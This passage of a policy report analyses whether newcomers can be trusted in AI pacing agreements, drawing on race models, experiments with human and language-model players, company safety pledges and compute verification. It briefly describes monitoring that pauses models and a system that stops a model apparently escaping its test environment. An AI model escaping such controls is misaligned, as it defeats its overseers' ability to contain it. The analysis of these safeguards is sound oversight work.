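| Newcomer far behind | 0.05 | 0.1 | 6 periods |
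| Medium-sized incumbent | 0.2 | 1 | 2 periods |
| Largest incumbent | 0.4 | 1 | 4 periods |

The three newcomers in the table have the same small stake, yet one can be trusted for six periods and another not even for one. They differ in how close they are to the lead. A company two years behind that secretly races for six months still ends up with an inferior model, so it can win few customers, whereas a company level with the leaders could use the same six months to take the market.

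The argument is therefore strongest for newcomers about to reach the frontier and weakest for those far behind, whose restraint also matters least. As a newcomer approaches the frontier, its potential gain from cheating may rise within months, while its share under the agreement stays fixed. The signatories could address this by raising its share as it advances. If they detect cheating after two periods, a newcomer that could take the whole prize by cheating needs a share of at least 19% to make compliance worthwhile. At most five such developers could each have that much, and competitors dividing a market this way would face antitrust problems.

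The assumption that a cheat earns nothing after detection is more realistic for a newcomer than for an incumbent. A start-up typically rents its computing power and lives on money from a few investors. If its suppliers or investors withdrew, it would have to stop almost at once, whereas an incumbent with its own data centres and revenue could carry on. This dependence is the best reply to the premise that newcomers have little to lose, since a small company may be much easier to punish than a large one. But the suppliers and investors have to be willing to cut the newcomer off. Investors profit if it wins the race, and chip companies profit from selling to it, so neither will cut it off without a reason of their own.

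### Catching up under an equal limit

If nobody can cut off a cheat, the remaining threat is that everyone will start racing again. That threat may not frighten a newcomer. Suppose it expects a share f of the prize in an open race. It then keeps its promise only if:

g(1 − δ^k) + fδ^k ≤ s

If the others detect cheating after one period, the promise of the newcomer that is far behind (s = 0.05, g = 0.1) fails once it expects more than about 4.4% of the prize from an open race. If detection takes six periods, that threshold falls to about 0.6%. The six periods of trust in the table therefore depend on an almost total penalty. A newcomer that expects to do as well in a race as under the agreement will break it whenever cheating brings any gain.

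This supports the premise that equal restraint is a bad bargain for whoever is behind. The newcomer would give up its only way of catching up, while the leaders would keep their lead. The danger of the race gives the newcomer a reason to accept restraint, but only if it believes the danger is real and thinks its own restraint would reduce it.

But an agreement doesn't have to slow every firm equally. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes an equilibrium in which the trailing firm always moves at full speed. The leading firm advances a certain distance beyond what safety knowledge can handle, then waits until either safety knowledge or the trailing firm catches up. The trailing firm adds no danger while it catches up, because danger in this model depends only on the most advanced firm. Once the two firms are level, they have the same incentives, and the newcomer is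 no longer at a disadvantage.

For an agreement, this would mean setting a common ceiling on capability instead of a common speed. Newcomers could develop freely below the ceiling and would owe restraint only once they reached it, but the leaders would have to accept losing their lead. The model also assumes only two firms, which work equally carefully. A newcomer with poor security or weak safeguards can do serious harm with an AI model well below the frontier, so exempting newcomers from every kind of safeguard below the ceiling would be too generous.

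### Races between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examined how people behave under this kind of pressure. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them at random as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and if the players were tied, they split the prize.

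Only a player who won or tied for first place risked a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The gambles they chose in a separate test beforehand did not predict how they played either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. That comparison is less reliable because the groups differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60%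 group.

The finding in the paper's title comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern in these analyses is imitation. In one, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. In an analysis that controlled for players' first choices, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong, was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Without that control, the reduction was about a fifth and the p-value was 0.113. In a simpler analysis that did not separate cases by what the players had just done, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

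The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors than that those who are behind start it. So one careless newcomer could matter to an agreement even if it never wins, because others may copy it.

The design limits what we can infer about newcomers from the results. Both players started level, so nobody entered late. A trailing player had less to fear from choosing Unsafe, since only winners could suffer a setback. An Unsafe choice lowered the opponent's earnings and could make the opponent lose the prize. However, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI disaster could also harm rivals and the public. Most importantly, the players could not communicate or make promises. The experiment therefore measures the pressure on competitors when they have no agreement, and Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitment, monitoring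 and a coordinated slowdown next.

### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with language models as players. It compared 420 sequences of choices, 60 from each of seven models, with the 340 human sequences. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The proportion was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap in the race best predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

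Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. When the instructions didn't describe the character of the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its turns when leading and 33% when last. When they described an executive with a strong taste for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers suspect this is because choosing Unsafe is how players take the lead. Position made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

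These results are only weak evidence about companies. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of those about the current state of the race. Language models may therefore produce plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Still, the repetition does not support a general rule that whoever falls behind becomes reckless.

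The two papers together offer some evidence on whether people hold back only when it benefits them. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whatever strategy earns the most. Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of it predicts that players who copy success closely will choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. People actually chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. They were more careful than predicted where the risk was low or moderate, and much less careful where it was high. Conscience or habit may explain some of this, but random choice would produce a similar pattern, and the version of the model that fits the data best includes a good deal of randomness.

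### Developers that cannot sign yet

A company that will be founded next year cannot sign an agreement today, and nobody can negotiate on its behalf. But many of its future founders probably work at the companies that would sign, as the founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines once worked at OpenAI. The new company will also need investors, chips and a country to operate in, and any of these could come with conditions. A law, unlike a contract, binds companies founded after it takes effect.

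Another reply is that an agreement can be worth having even if it lasts only until a newcomer reaches the frontier. Amodei's case for pacing, for example, depends on a delay of only a year or two. If newcomers typically need longer than that to catch up, the leaders could promise restraint for a fixed period and review the promise as newcomers get close.

This works only if the leaders can agree on when a newcomer has come too close. A competitor clause would let a signatory relax a safeguard when a rival lacks it, so a signatory that wanted to race would have a reason to exaggerate a start-up's progress. The signatories would therefore need reliable information about companies that had not signed the agreement.

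### Whether restraint at the top attracts entrants

A cartel that raises prices attracts producers from outside, and restraint among AI developers could likewise attract new entrants. If the best available models improve more slowly, an outsider has less catching up to do, and there are already customers who want a more capable model than the leaders will sell them.

The danger of the technology may not put entrants off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists teach,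 that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Entry is not always attractive, however. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. It finds that competition can cause a race to the bottom if being first brings an advantage, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related. But competition can also lead to too little entry, because a firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rivals' experiments. If the leaders release less, such a firm has less to learn from and may wait longer. The same applies to developers that build on openly released models, because those models limit how far they can advance. But the leaders' restraint would be an opportunity for a start-up with its own research methods.

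Theoretical models also differ on how existing competitors respond when one of them holds back. According to UChicago Harris, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the prize. Suppose N laboratories are level and one slightly reduces its research. The others slow down if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. With two laboratories, the threshold is zero, so the other always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. Each newcomer that draws level therefore makes it more likely that the others will speed up when one laboratory holds back. But Gan assumes that all the laboratories are in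 the race from the start, so the condition doesn't show how many outsiders would enter.

### Whether more developers mean more danger

The worry about entry assumes that a race with more developers is more dangerous, and a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports this assumption. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

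The result depends on newcomers splitting a fixed pool of resources into smaller portions, but a real newcomer often brings new money. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety where there are few competitors, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. The economists suggest limiting the number of developers and supporting those that remain. They also see merit in a public developer that puts safety first, a newcomer that would make the race safer.

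A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached nearly the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the probability of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A player that is stricter than the rest is less likely to win and makes no one safer, so in equilibrium all choose the same level of restriction. Adding players beyond two generally makes them more careful, because with many competitors a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins.

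Which levels of restrictions can last depends only on the most reckless player, meaning the one that values winning most relative to avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose that three players value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and that their chances of winning are proportional to how loose their restrictions are. By the paper's formula, a level of restrictions can then last only if loosening them by 1% would lower everyone's chance of survival by at least 0.022%. If a fourth player with the same values joins, the threshold falls to 0.018%, so the temptation to loosen is slightly weaker. If the fourth player instead values winning five times as much as the others do, the threshold rises to 0.083%. In general, only looser and more dangerous levels can then last, and the three original players adopt them too.

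The two models differ because they describe different kinds of competition. In the later one, firms race to be first and give up safety work to move faster. In the earlier one, every player has a product to sell, and the only downside of restrictions is lost competitive strength. Frontier developers face both kinds of competition, so the number of newcomers alone does not determine how dangerous a race becomes. Polborn's result suggests that the leaders should worry less about how many companies enter and more about whether one of them values winning far above avoiding the danger.

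### Incumbents face the same temptation

These calculations also apply to incumbents. A medium-sized incumbent that could seize the whole prize is harder to trust than a newcomer that is far behind, because its rivals have to detect cheating within two periods instead of six. An incumbent may also find it easier to cheat unnoticed, because one more training run in its large data centres would attract little attention. When a start-up rents its computers, at least one outsider knows how much it uses them.

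A newcomer goes through a period when its promises deserve less trust than those of an established rival with the same abilities. This period begins when the company is close enough to the lead to gain a great deal by racing, and ends when it has significant revenue and reputation to lose. The company can shorten the period by earning money quickly, but the surest way to do that is to release more capable models, which an agreement on pacing would require it to delay.

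## Which safety pledges have held so far

AI companies have been making public safety pledges since 2023, and some have become inconvenient to keep. Some pledges apply unconditionally from the day a company makes them. Others are if-then commitments, and a few are rival-conditional, meaning they apply only while other developers behave in a stated way. Rival-conditional pledges have the shortest record, and the agreement that frontier developers are now discussing would be of this type.

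### Early promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made unconditional pledges at the White House. According to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*, they promised to have staff and outsiders search their models for dangerous flaws, to share information about risks, to restrict access to unreleased models and to reward people who report problems. Nine more companies later made the same promises.

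In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on the eight commitments. They used a detailed scoring scheme and gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

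The scores measure how much of each promise an outsider can confirm. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. For a rival deciding whether to rely on a promise, being able to confirm it matters almost as much as whether the company kept it.

Inflection, a start-up little more than a year old, was the newcomer among the original seven signatories. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped building frontier models. Microsoft had signed the same pledges, but the researchers could as easily have gone to a company that had made none.

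Safety pledges can fail even when they are specific. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible for this research never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish a policy on severe risks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. METR had counted twelve such policies by December 2025, all from signatories, so a majority kept the promise to publish, though some were late. The promise not to develop or deploy is much harder to assess, because it applies only if the company itself finds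 that it cannot control a risk.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. These cover safety teams, testing, data security and transparency. It is unclear how well the signatories have kept them.

### If-then commitments when the condition arrives

An if-then commitment faces its real test when a company's own models approach the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, described itself as the first public commitment of its kind. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models.

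In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining a later revision, says that the company could not be sure whether some models had crossed its thresholds and applied the safeguards as a precaution. To meet the standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says the cost to the business was reasonable. The commitment therefore held even though the company could have argued that the safeguards were not yet required.

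But in the month the standard came into force, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that theft by a few employees would not much affect the risks ASL-3 addresses. Two months earlier, it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records both changes.

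Anthropic has also admitted to smaller lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company considered the added risk minimal and loosened the testing schedule from every three months to every six.

Anthropic disclosed all of this, and some of the changes may well have been improvements. But Anthropic was revising a standard that it had to meet itself, and by July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions in less than three years. A rival could rely only on the version in force at the time.

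In a commercially more costly example, OpenAI decided in late September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. About seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Outsiders cannot tell how close the earlier model came to meeting the criteria, but OpenAI did hold back a finished flagship model while competing with other developers.

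### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This was the most demanding part of the policy. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no such promise.

Anthropic's old pledge was to pause whatever other developers did, with an exception. In a footnote to the 2024 version, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and thereby put the world at serious risk. In that case, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

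The new policy has two lists. One sets out what Anthropic intends to do regardless of its rivals. The other contains more ambitious safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, and by the time a longer laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available.
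- Governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. It had expected that models reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together.
- The safeguards for the highest levels may be impossible for one company. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

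Anthropic's underlying argument is about collective action. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old pledge in name by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have defeated the pledge's purpose.

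Anthropic's argument holds if the danger comes only from the most reckless developer, as in Polborn's model. If every laboratory's speed adds to the danger, as in Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down does reduce it, though it loses heavily by doing so. The July attack on Hugging Face, which came from a single company's test, looks more like Gan's case. A developer that paused for lack of safeguards would at least have avoided causing such an incident itself.

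Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, faulted the companies, telling Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law (Atlas Daily, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said in November that Anthropic should be judged by its actions, and that it had backed exactly one federal bill, which did little of what the company's chief executive recommends in his essays (Common Dreams). These criticisms can be fair even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would achieve little, because they concern what it did to change its circumstances.

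For other developers, the timing matters most. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the levels where compliance would have been hardest. That was more honest than waiting and then breaking its word, but it also means that the pledge to pause ended before it could become difficult to keep, as the theory of commitment problems predicts.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and grades itself against a published list of safety goals. By April it had met two of them by launching several ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It describes the goals as public targets and "not hard commitments".

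### Competitor clauses

The frameworks of all three leading laboratories contain competitor clauses, which tie safeguards to rivals' conduct, but the clauses work differently.

| Framework | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area |
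| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own protocols in full |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All competitors at or near the same level have strong safeguards | It will match or exceed them, and delay until it can |

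To use its clause, OpenAI has to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says, more vaguely, that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone applies them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on others.

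Anthropic's July 2026 version also covers a case where one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. In that case, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

The clauses also work differently when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it may relax any safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and without that evidence it hasn't committed to any delay. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgment.

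A newcomer could release Anthropic from both its promises to delay. Suppose four frontier developers can all show that their most powerful models are safe, and a start-up that has published nothing is about to train an equally powerful one. Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead, and it could no longer say that all its competitors had strong safeguards, so neither promise would apply. The company does say it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. Under OpenAI's clause, the same start-up could give OpenAI grounds to reduce its safeguards, but they would have to remain stronger than the start-up's.

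These clauses resemble the most successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, where developers work safely with those who commit and race against those who refuse. But in that model, everyone can see who has committed and who has cheated. Without that information, a competitor clause leaves each developer to decide for itself whether its rivals' actions free it from its pledge.

Anthropic's two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the rate of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test concerns actual progress, so it would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles held overall progress steady.

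The clauses have barely been tested. In its July text, Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while careless rivals press on, has not yet arisen. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* criticized Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

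### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is the closest frontier developers have come so far to a common pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The six companies do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed the 2023 pledges. The only recent American start-up among the six is xAI, which Elon Musk launched in 2023.

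The document describes four layers of oversight:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also stop models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

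The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could say they had complied.

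The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, found that the four commitments add little to what frontier developers had already promised. It thought the companies' statement that they "will meet regularly" to set safety standards might matter more (Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Any stricter agreement would have to start with such meetings.

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. None of these dates had arrived by 4 December,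 so it is too early to say whether the signatories are keeping their pledges. The dates do make part of the Accord checkable, such as whether each company has an auditor in January.

### What companies did on their own

While these joint promises were being developed, some developers slowed parts of their work on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The company also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that stops a model when it appears to be escaping its test environment, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April (Fortune, 2026).

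Anthropic went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's measures as first steps towards the law it proposed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it helps build its successors. The other main measure is to delay pre-training of the next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that more than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

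The two-week wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, another safety non-profit, thinks even 60 to 90 days is too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The exemption for safety work also lets Anthropic decide which research counts as safety, and the same experiment can often serve both safety and other research.

A different weakness of the six-week delay is that outsiders cannot observe it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The delay was also not new, since Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches still believes the company did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

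It is unclear how much Anthropic will lose from the delay. It released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic apparently lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

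Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, stated in an April revision that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and used that freedom in November. The pause is real evidence about the company's intentions, but rivals planning their own training runs need to know what Anthropic will do next time, and it has not committed to either course.

OpenAI's most notable step that month came on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better (Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026)). Unlike a common speed limit, such a ceiling would let newcomers catch up.

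Pachocki's proposal also shows how hard such a ceiling is to define. Among other measures, he suggests perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones, and does not propose that range as the ceiling. Each laboratory uses different data, so the numbers are not comparable between companies. Perplexity measured after pre-training also does not reflect any capabilities a model gains in later training. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and common standards for evaluation.

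OpenAI kept selling new models in the meantime, releasing two for professional use on 17 November and a version for everyday conversation six days later. Exame, citing Axios, reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord and accepted its dates. They can meet those obligations without postponing any training, but it is not established whether any of the three met them that autumn.

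### How newcomers compare

The table covers six companies that are new to the frontier or still trying to reach it. Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, aims to build open frontier models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. "Not established" means there is no clear public evidence either way.

| Developer | Signed | Published policy on severe risks | Submitted to outside testing |
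|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Seoul commitments (2024), safety chapter of the EU code of practice (2025), White House Accord (2026) | Yes, draft in February 2025 and final version in August 2025 | Auditor due by 31 December 2026; earlier testing not established |
| Mistral | Seoul commitments (2024), EU code of practice (2025) | None on METR's list of December 2025 | Not established |
| DeepSeek | Chinese industry commitments (2024) | None on METR's list | Not established; US government testers examined its open models in 2025 |
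| Thinking Machines | Not established | None on METR's list | Not established |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not established | None on METR's list | Not established |
| Reflection AI | Not established | None on METR's list | Not established |

Developers of open models, such as DeepSeek, differ from the rest in that outsiders can download and test their models without permission. But outsiders can do so only after release, when a dangerous model would already be in circulation.

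By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published safety policies, but xAI was the only one of the six newcomers to have done so. Mistral had not, although it had promised one in Seoul. Size does not fully explain the gap, because Magic and Cohere, both much smaller than the leaders, did publish policies.

It is harder to say whether newcomers break their promises more often. xAI is the best newcomer to compare with incumbents because it has signed the most pledges. Its draft policy of February 2025 promised a finished version within three months, but that version took six. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish the model's safety information until August. Google had similarly given the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. On this limited evidence, xAI's lapses look similar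 to those of an incumbent.

The other five have promised too little for anyone to judge their reliability. The incumbents' failures are also easier to find, because critics can compare a company's conduct with the detailed policies it publishes. And none of the start-ups without a frontier model has yet had to choose between keeping a safeguard and having a chance to take the lead. That choice would reveal the most about their promises.

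## Verifying compute reports

Many of the pledges AI companies have made since 2023 are hard for outsiders to verify. Training compute should be easier to check, because a large training run takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and developers usually depend on other companies to make and power those chips. If frontier developers could trust a newcomer's compute figures, they would know roughly how close it was to the frontier and whether it was keeping to an agreed limit.

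### What a report would contain

A useful report would give the model's size, the amount of training data, the type and number of chips, how long they ran, and the total number of operations. These figures have to be consistent with each other, so an outsider who can confirm some of them can use those to check the others.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that become its weights. It reads its training data as tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives a standard approximation:

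training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, the total is about 10^26 FLOP. The hardware provides another way to reach the same figure:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for this kind of work. At 40% utilization, it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, the example run takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 70 million chip-hours.

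Utilization is the figure most open to dispute. If an outsider can confirm only the 70 million chip-hours, the total would be 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%, so the developer could plausibly claim to be above or below a threshold of 10^26. An outsider could calculate the total from the number of parameters and training tokens instead, but developers often treat both as trade secrets.

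### The American reporting rule

President Biden's executive order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government how much compute they used, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23.

Owners of computing clusters also had to report a cluster's location and capacity if its theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations per second. The 29,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of about 2.9 × 10^19, so their owner would not have had to report the cluster, although it could train a reportable model in 100 days.

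Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the government relied on companies' own compute figures. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on taking office (DLA Piper, 2025). Some state and European laws still use compute thresholds.

### What suppliers and inspectors can see

Several outsiders could confirm part of a report without the developer's help.

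| Quantity | Cloud provider | Chip seller | Electricity supplier | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Yes, for chips it rents out | Yes, when it sells them | No | Yes, at sites it visits |
| Hours of use | Yes | No | Roughly, from demand | Only from logs or sensors |
| Utilization | Sometimes | No | No | Only from logs or sensors |
| Parameters and tokens | Not normally | No | No | Only from the developer's records |
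| Total compute | Good estimate | Upper limit | Rough upper limit | Depends on access |

Cloud providers know the most about their customers' compute use. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), they already record which hardware each customer rents and for how long for billing, and customers can hardly falsify those records. They also monitor power use and network traffic, and some monitor how busy the chips are. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

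A chip seller can work out how much computing a buyer could do, but not what computing the buyer did. The seller may not even know who uses the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips often reach customers through server builders, distributors and a scattered network of resellers.

An electricity supplier would notice a run of this size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 29,000 of them need about 20 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. That is over a hundred times the power used to train the open model BLOOM, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts at 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But the same paper warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

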